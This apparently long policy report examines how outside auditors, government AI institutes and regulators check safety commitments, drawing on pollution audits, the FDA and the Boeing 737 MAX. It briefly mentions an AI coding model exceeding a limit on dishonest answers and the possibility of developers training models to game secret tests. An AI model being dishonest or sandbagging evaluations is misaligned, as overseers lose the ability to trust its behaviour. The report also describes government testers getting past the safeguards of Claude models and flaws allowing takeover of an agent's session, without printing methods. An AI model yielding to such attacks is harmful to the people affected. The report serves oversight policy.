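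Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to come under new rules, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
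- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

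The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. For 73% of plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

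The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of them in the second year) and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still reporting readings just below the particle limit for too many plants.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces it by at most about half.

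The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer might likewise do little about an honest report of a missed deadline if nobody else was likely to act on it.

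The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began a year later. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not assign it at random. They expected the parts to work best together, since an auditor paid more but never re-checked could simply keep the extra money.

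The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the researchers call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors.

### Factory inspections and car tests

Big brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories break rules on safety, working hours and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors reported about 8% fewer violations. They reported about 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

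The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time and allowed for violations tending to fall from one audit to the next. But nobody assigned the payer at random or re-checked the factories to see how many violations the auditors had missed. The effects are also far smaller than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factory paid, so the auditing company still had to satisfy the brands.

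Car inspection stations in Chile passed more vehicles when drivers could shop around. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles there, where the government decides how many private operators can work in each area. When a new competitor entered, existing stations began passing nearly ten percentage points more vehicles. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so the failure rate roughly halved. Pass rates started to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

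The effect was strongest where a single operator had previously had no competition, which could explain why earlier American studies found little effect. In New York, where drivers already had many stations to choose from, an extra competitor nearby raised pass rates by less than 0.1 points. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) nevertheless found that stations with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed, and the incentive model assumes that stations fear this loss.

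Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in areas with a new competitor. This finding is less certain than the effect on pass rates, because the government mainly added operators where the number of vehicles had grown, and the extra traffic could have made the air worse on its own.

### Few reviewers and few clients

AI developers have few qualified reviewers to choose from. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20.

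This scarcity gives reviewers some protection, because a developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find an equally good replacement. But where review is voluntary, the developer can also skip it. If review became compulsory and many new firms offered it, developers could shop for a lenient one, as Chilean drivers did. Increasing the supply of reviewers without changing who picks them could therefore make their reports less reliable.

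AI reviewers also have few potential clients. An audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 plants as clients, so losing one did limited damage. An AI reviewer with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. Returning reviewers may also overlook things that a newcomer would notice, if the factory study is a guide, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since 2025. But returning reviewers also know much more about how the company works, which is an advantage in such a technical field.

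Refusing payment does not make a reviewer fully independent. METR, for example, still needs developers' models and staff to do its work. Brundage and colleagues warn that a reviewer may avoid findings that could endanger its access to the next model. In the incentive model, the value of that access replaces the lost fees.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access within months of METR's critical review in May 2026, which is reassuring. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had invited criticism. Another developer might react differently, and outsiders can't tell when a reviewer has softened a finding before publication.

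A reviewer's past or future job at a developer can create the same pressure. Developers recruit from the small group of people who can review them, so a reviewer may hesitate to embarrass a company where she hopes to work. A reviewer who has just left a developer may be judging tests she helped design, or the work of friends.

The White House accord leaves most of these questions open. Desai points out that it doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. It could also agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

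Desai's own company sells accredited assessments of this kind, but her warning about firms with several roles fits research on other industries. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarizes that research and lists the chance to sell a client other services among the factors that make monitors more lenient.

### What the remedies cost in expertise

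A public body could assign reviewers to developers. Italy did something similar in 2011, when it began replacing auditors chosen by each town's mayor with auditors drawn at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns' finances improved as a result, and improved more where auditors had more expertise.

If AI reviewers were assigned at random, a cybersecurity specialist could end up judging a test of biological weapons knowledge. The public body could draw separately within each specialty, but the draw would change little in a specialty with only two qualified organisations. A newly assigned reviewer would also have to learn how the developer works, and METR's deepest assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks even though the two already knew each other. Developers might have good reason to object to a reviewer, such as close ties to a rival. For car inspections,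 Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning drivers to stations but letting them pay to switch. A developer could similarly pay to refuse one reviewer, as long as it did not choose the next.

Paying reviewers from a common pool would be affordable. Quarterly reviews of one subject at twelve developers would require 29 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $14.5 million, or about $1.2 million per developer. The pool would need to compete with the salaries developers pay, or the best reviewers would leave.

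Bond ratings show that reviewers can become more lenient when the companies they review pay them. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared its ratings with those given to the same bonds by its rival Moody's, which had already made the same change. Standard & Poor's had been the stricter of the two, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after the switch. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

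Yet *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and faster at predicting defaults, perhaps because the closer relationship gave them more private information. Developers might likewise be more open with a reviewer they hired. A pool would work better if developers also had a legal duty to provide evidence.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay for reviews, but they see insurers as promising funders because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer could have biases of its own, so replacing one interested payer with another may only change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants gave a company a higher rating when an important client of the rating agency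 stood to gain from the company's success, and a lower one when the client had bet against it.

Reviewers who could lose their accreditation have a reason to report accurately, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified and many still reported false readings. Accredited reviewers' work therefore needs to be re-checked, perhaps by the public "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Short and colleagues found that auditors with more training courses reported more violations, but those with graduate degrees did not clearly do so. Requiring formal auditing qualifications for accreditation could exclude the people who best understand AI models.

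Rotation brings in reviewers with fewer ties to the developer, but each change loses what the previous reviewers had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment should probably last more than a year where a client is hard to get to know. The same reviewing organisation could also stay on and rotate its staff, since the factory study found the effect for returning individuals, but this is difficult for an organisation with few suitable people. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period before people move between developers and reviewers in either direction. A one-year ban would remove a conflict of interest, but it would keep scarce experts from the work they know best.

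Disclosure preserves the most expertise because it excludes nobody. Reviewers would publish their fees, their other business with the developer, and any recent or planned job moves. The conflict of interest would remain, and readers would have to allow for it. In the ratings experiment, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, which suggests that informed readers can restrain a reviewer. Readers would have less influence over an AI review if the developer had redacted most of the evidence.

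Re-checking a random 20% of the work in the twelve-developer example would take a second team of only about six extra specialists. The team should begin with facts that a log or a live test can settle, because a reviewer cannot dismiss a contradiction about those facts as a difference of opinion.

The companies that must hire auditors under the accord by 31 December 2026 could each sign a non-renewable three-year contract with their auditor without waiting for a public body. The contract would bar the company from cancelling because of an unwelcome finding. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works and would have no future fees from it to protect. But the company would still choose the auditor, and might choose one with a reputation for leniency.

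## Government AI institutes and testing by agreement

Taxpayers fund government AI institutes, so a developer can't influence them by withholding fees or offering more work. But the British and American institutes have needed developers' permission to test models before release. Their main job has also been to find out what models can do, not to check whether developers have followed their risk plans.

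### The first two institutes

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and the public. The government justified the institute by arguing that developers did most of the testing themselves, that nobody outside could verify their results, and that some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have.

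The institute had no legal powers. The founding paper described it as "not a regulator", made information-sharing voluntary and left every release decision to the developer.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers, who put sets of questions to models, had experts try to break the safeguards, and tested whether models could carry out long tasks alone. The institute said it could not test every model, so it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It kept its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming the tests, and planned to publish only "a select portion" of the results. It called its work a "secondary check" on what developers did themselves.

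The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies and work closely with the British institute in doing so.

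NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum period for testing before release, no right for the institute to publish its findings and no consequence for a company that refused or delayed access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

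### Testing a model and checking a plan

Neither the British institute's founding documents nor the American announcement gives an institute the job of checking that a developer kept to its safety framework or its dates. The British founding paper comes closest. Its list of research projects the institute might pursue includes developing methods to verify compliance with governments' rules on AI, but the description of that project doesn't mention developers' own promises.

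*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper supported by Google, makes a similar distinction. It defines an outside evaluation as an assessment of a model's abilities, safety or security, and it classes checks on whether a finished system complies with rules separately.

In July, an institute could test a new model from the invented developer that promised a security upgrade by 30 June, and correctly report that the safeguards block questions about nerve agents. But its testers would have no reason to check who can copy the model's weights. They would not learn that the upgrade was late, and might not even know that the company had promised it.

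The two jobs overlap when a developer promises something about a model's behaviour. An institute with early access could have found before the release that xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers. But someone would have had to tell its testers about the limit, and xAI could still have argued that it did not apply.

### What the tests found

In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of their first joint test, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known methods to get around the model's safeguards, and in most cases it answered questions it should have refused. The institutes had tested the model before its release but published the results four weeks after it, without saying what Anthropic had changed in response.

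A test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, had a clearer result. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws, which an attacker could have combined to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That is a much better response than the Belfer Center researchers found for most outside warnings, although the public has only OpenAI's account of the repair.

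On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Xander Davies wrote that the British institute's testers, whom he leads, had got past the model's safeguards. They had needed only a few hours to make it give malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of a malicious task, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The testing must therefore have begun before the release. The institute had found a serious weakness, but it was up to Anthropic whether to release the model anyway.

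### Access that did not arrive

Developers have not always given the institutes the early access that governments expected. Politico reported in April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the British institute anything like pre-release access. The others had not clearly broken a promise, because by the institute's account the companies at the summit had "recognised the importance" of working together on testing without committing to a date or a particular model.

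Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 raised the same question. The company eventually said that the institute had been among the testers, but this did not establish whether the testing took place before the March release.

Outsiders can't easily tell why an institute didn't test a particular model, because the institutes don't have time to test everything. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the British institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. The developer of any other model might have refused access or offered it too late, or the institute might have decided to spend its time on something else.

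### New names and narrower remits

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation within government that tests leading AI systems before release and informs policymakers. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security, including the dangers of foreign AI systems.

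In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI test models from all five developers before and after release.

The public soon learned less about this work. The Commerce Department's page about the new agreements disappeared within a week, and officials did not immediately explain why (ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

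CAISI's leadership had also been unstable. Axios notes that one director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. Even an institute that is independent of developers can be unable to report freely, because it answers to the government in power.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a larger part in testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

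1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences.

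The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government a single day and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order counts the days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. It creates no licensing requirement and covers hacking rather than the full range of dangers in developers' frameworks.

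The order gave officials 60 days to design the detailed framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they finished on time, according to a White House official who would not say what the framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

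The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Time before release | Who can publish | If a developer refuses or is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, from 2023 | Models that developers agree to share | No fixed period | The institute, leaving out secrets | No penalty |
| US agreements, August 2024 | Major new models from two developers | No period announced | No terms announced | No legal duty to provide access |
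| US agreements, May 2026 | Models from five developers | No period announced | CAISI, until it was reportedly told to stop in June | No penalty announced |
| US order, June 2026 | Models that the NSA judges to be highly capable hackers | Up to 30 days before other partners get access | The order requires no public report | No penalty in the order; the framework is secret |

### Forcing Anthropic to withdraw its models

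Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban also covered the company's foreign employees.

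Anthropic called the instruction an "export controls directive", meaning it used powers designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The government did not publish it, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that a warning from Amazon about a way past the safeguards prompted the directive. Some people had suspected that the British institute's findings were the cause.

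The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

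The government therefore had enforcement power all along. It took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, whereas outsiders who accused developers of crossing their own thresholds could not stop any sales. But the government acted on a danger it saw in the model and did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment. No published rule specified in advance what would lead to a shutdown or how Anthropic could end one.

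People with different politics have criticised this way of using the power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "arbitrary". Both objections are compatible with governments having the power to stop a release. Anthropic has argued that they should have it, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

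The security commitments that ended the shutdown could be easier to enforce than anything in a voluntary framework, because Anthropic knows the government can take its models off the market. They would work best if each had a date and a named official to check it.

### Measuring adherence to a secret standard

No one can tell whether a company has met a standard without knowing what the standard requires and what the company did. For the August framework, participating companies and some officials may know both. The public knows neither, so it can't tell whether a developer gave the government 30 days or three, or whether officials finished their tests before the model came out.

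De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that parts of the process should stay secret. If developers knew the exact hacking tests, they could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn which attacks work. But governments have published a rule while keeping the test secret before. Export rules for encryption stated the key length that made a product subject to controls, while the methods officials used to assess products stayed classified.

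De Mooy proposes that the government publish which capabilities trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they found. She would also let a model go ahead when the time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. The yearly figures would at least let outsiders notice reviews that ran late. For now, a company could tell customers that its model had completed the government's review, and they would have no way of knowing what that meant.

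Attempts to see the framework have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for it on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it.

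By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it isn't clear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models even if no developer refused it.

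Officials with security clearance could still check the process. An inspector general, for example, could compare the framework with a log of reviews and report to Congress in private. This would help correct failures, but the public would have to trust that the checks were happening.

### Whether voluntary access is worth its limits

The James Madison Institute argues that the government does not need coercive powers, because CAISI already tests leading models by agreement. The record partly supports this. The number of cooperating developers grew from two in 2024 to five in 2026 without a law, and the institutes gained years of practice testing the best models. A developer that expects help rather than a fine may also share an unfinished model and admit its weaknesses. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is an example of how this should work.

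The June shutdown may have made developers less open. One company lost its best product for 19 days, reportedly because of a warning about its safeguards, which gives its rivals a reason to keep any weaknesses they find to themselves. Developers could more safely share weaknesses with a tester that had no influence over enforcement, but few governments would want their testers to stay silent about a serious danger.

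Voluntary access is much less suitable for finding missed deadlines, because the developers with the most to hide can ask the verifier to come later. Suppose ten developers promise a security upgrade by 30 June and four of them miss the date. An institute that visits all ten and catches 80% of the late upgrades will find about three. But if three of the four late developers put off the visit until autumn, the institute will visit only seven companies and find 0.8 late upgrades on average. About 11% of developers will then appear to have been late, when the true figure is 40%.

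Like METR, the institute has a reason to be gentle with the companies it does visit, because it needs them to keep giving it access. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding to protect its access, and the British institute announced its success against Fable 5 on the day of the release. But both publish selectively, so softened findings would be hard to spot.

Some of these problems are easy to remedy. For every major model, an institute could publish when it asked for access, when access began and when the model was released. These dates would not help a hacker or a rival. Readers would then see that three companies had postponed their visits, and could treat the low figure for late upgrades with suspicion.

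To check plans as well as models, an institute would also need a list of each developer's dated commitments and a right, which the developer cannot withdraw, to see evidence. The June order provides neither, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a compulsory system would need the order's classified test. The test could show that a model had become dangerous enough to require a safeguard, but someone with the right to enter the company would still have to check whether the safeguard was in place.

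## Public bodies that date and track promised work: medicines, aviation and climate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the studies that companies must carry out after their drugs go on sale, with each study's original deadlines and progress. Government AI institutes lack this kind of list. Britain's Climate Change Committee tracks the government's climate plans much as the FDA tracks these studies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking.

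| Role | Promised drug studies | Boeing 737 MAX | UK climate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | FDA and the company | Boeing, under FAA rules | Government |
| Implementer | Company | Boeing | Government, businesses and households |
| Timeline-setter | FDA, usually by agreement with the company | Boeing | Government and Parliament, on the Committee's advice |
| Verifier | FDA | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Climate Change Committee |
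| Enforcer | FDA | FAA | Parliament, voters and sometimes the courts |

### How the FDA tracks a study

A drug's trials before approval can miss a rare side effect or leave out children. The FDA can approve the drug anyway and require the company to study these questions later. The company may also agree in writing to studies that the law does not require.

A study's schedule normally has three milestones: the dates on which the company will submit its final study plan, finish the study and submit the final report. The company reports its progress every year, and the FDA gives the study one of seven labels. The table applies these labels to the invented developer that promised a security upgrade by 30 June.

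| Label | Drug study | Security upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Has not started, and the start date has not passed | It is March, and work should begin in April |
| Ongoing | On or ahead of the original schedule | Engineers are on schedule in May |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | Engineers have not finished by 1 July |
| Terminated | The company stopped early and has sent no final report | Managers cancel the upgrade and don't report why |
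| Submitted | The company has sent its final report | Managers report that the upgrade is finished |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has confirmed that the company met the requirement | A verifier has tried the old accounts and failed to get in |
| Released | The FDA has excused the company, for example because the study is no longer useful | The verifier agrees that a new system makes the upgrade unnecessary |

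The FDA counts a study as delayed if it is behind the original schedule, even when officials have accepted that the company needs more time. For studies in children, however, a company can ask for an extension at least 90 days before the deadline, and if the FDA agrees, the new date replaces the original one in the agency's records.

The labels also distinguish work that a company says it has finished from work that the FDA agrees is finished. Anthropic's roadmap has no equivalent of the FDA's agreement, because the company itself declares its goals complete.

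### How many studies run late

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* has the latest official figures, covering the year to September 2024. Of 1,636 required studies still open, 489 (30%) were off schedule. Studies in children were most often off schedule, at 41%, even though the FDA can reset their deadlines. The figure was 25% for safety studies and 17% for trials meant to confirm that a drug works.

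The overall figure includes 616 studies that were not yet due to begin. Without them, 48% of studies (489 of 1,020) were off schedule. But this overstates how often a typical study runs late, because finished studies soon drop off the list while late ones stay on it. Following one year's studies is fairer. Of the 316 that the FDA required in the 2018 financial year, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024 and were behind schedule on 24%. The FDA had released them from another 20%, and the rest were on schedule.

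Companies were late with only 20% of the open studies they had agreed to without a legal requirement. The comparison suggests that a legal duty is not enough to keep companies on schedule. It doesn't show that voluntary promises work better, because the voluntary studies may be easier.

The FDA also depends on companies to report their progress, and 101 of the 750 annual reports it expected that year never arrived. The FDA announced these figures in 2026, more than a year after the date they cover, although it updates a public database every quarter.

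A late study can leave patients exposed to the danger it was meant to investigate. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, against the advice of some of its own experts, and required a further safety study. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. The FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was meant to examine. The federal database correctly listed the study as delayed (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*), but this did not produce the missing evidence.

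### Confirmatory trials and the 2022 reform

Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug for a serious disease because it improves an early sign, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

A company that already sells the drug has less reason to hurry, since the trial costs money and could end its sales. If their doctor can already prescribe the drug, patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might not get it. HCPLive reported that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials completed or due by September 2021 were late.

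In 2022, the health department's inspector general, who checks the FDA's work, found that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials. In 35 of these cases, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*).

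In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. An FDA official later told a conference covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the agency previously could not refuse to approve a drug that met the other criteria just because the trial had not begun. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, according to the FDA Law Blog. Companies must now report on these trials about every 180 days instead of yearly, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

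*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that interviewees, including drug companies, insurers and patient groups, generally welcomed the changes. The FDA now looks for a realistic completion date, progress towards it and at least some enrolled patients before it treats a trial as under way. As Pink Sheet's *A Greater Power* points out, the FDA keeps some discretion because the law says it "may" require this, not that it must.

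Early evidence suggests that companies are starting confirmatory trials sooner. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or complete. Starting early should help companies finish early. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that cancer drugs that eventually won full approval took 2.78 years to do so if a trial was under way at accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if not.

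That gap probably exaggerates the effect of an early start. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, the study behind those figures, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, and a company with a promising drug may both start early and finish quickly. The study also left out drugs that never won full approval.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* examined all 344 accelerated approvals through 2024 and found that both full approvals and withdrawals were coming faster. But a drug approved in 2022 could only appear among the completed cases if it received full approval or was withdrawn in less than three years, so recent drugs would look fast even if nothing had changed. The trend also began before the new law, so the law can't explain all of it. RAPS reports that the time from approval to withdrawal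 fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023. The law has probably made companies start trials sooner, but most trials that began under it are too recent to show whether companies also finish them sooner.

The FDA can also reduce the number of late trials by allowing more time. It gave companies more than five years for 34.2% of the confirmatory trials in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. China allowed that long for only 2.9%, although most Chinese review reports set no definite deadline. If a tracker counted only missed dates, a slow schedule would score better than an ambitious one.

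The FDA often grants regular approval to cancer drugs based on early signs such as tumour shrinkage. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial as accelerated approval, and a tracking system cannot report delays in a trial that the FDA never required. Researchers who examined 385 cancer approvals warned that granting regular approval in this way removes a "safety net" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*).

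### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA has too few specialists to examine every part of a new aircraft. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Some Boeing employees therefore check on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs meet safety rules. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees, and they reported to it directly. Boeing then began selecting them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

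Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee, who reported in September 2020, and the transportation department's inspector general traced what people at Boeing had known.

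| Year | What Boeing staff knew | Who else knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic | Several employees acting for the FAA; House investigators found no sign that they told the agency |
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training | An employee acting for the FAA, who agreed with a plan to describe it differently outside the company |
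| 2016 | Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds | FAA flight-test staff, but not key certification engineers or the officials who decided on pilot training |
| 2017 | An alert that should have warned pilots of conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the aircraft | The FAA learned of this only after the first crash |

Some of the silence had a commercial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so drawing attention to MCAS could have been expensive. A whistleblower also gave the House committee a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

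The way the FAA divided the work made matters worse. At the start of the project it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's team. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on MCAS. FAA engineers knew about the early, weaker version of the software, but Boeing did not send them certification documents describing the stronger one. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported that information about MCAS was so fragmented that the FAA could not properly assess the whole system.

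After the 2016 change, FAA staff who had reviewed the original design could have sincerely believed that they had already dealt with MCAS. An evaluator who tests an AI model in March may be in the same position if the developer gives the model new tools in May.

Better information alone would not have been enough. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protection for the aircraft's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the fleet, but it warned pilots, let the aircraft keep flying and accepted Boeing's schedule for new software. The second crash came before the software was ready.

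Unlike some other inquiries, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary did not blame delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that delegation was a sound way to use limited expertise, though it recommended improvements. This view is reasonable for delegation in general, since American airlines had a very good safety record under it, but it is harder to apply to MCAS, where the people with the expertise did not pass on what they knew.

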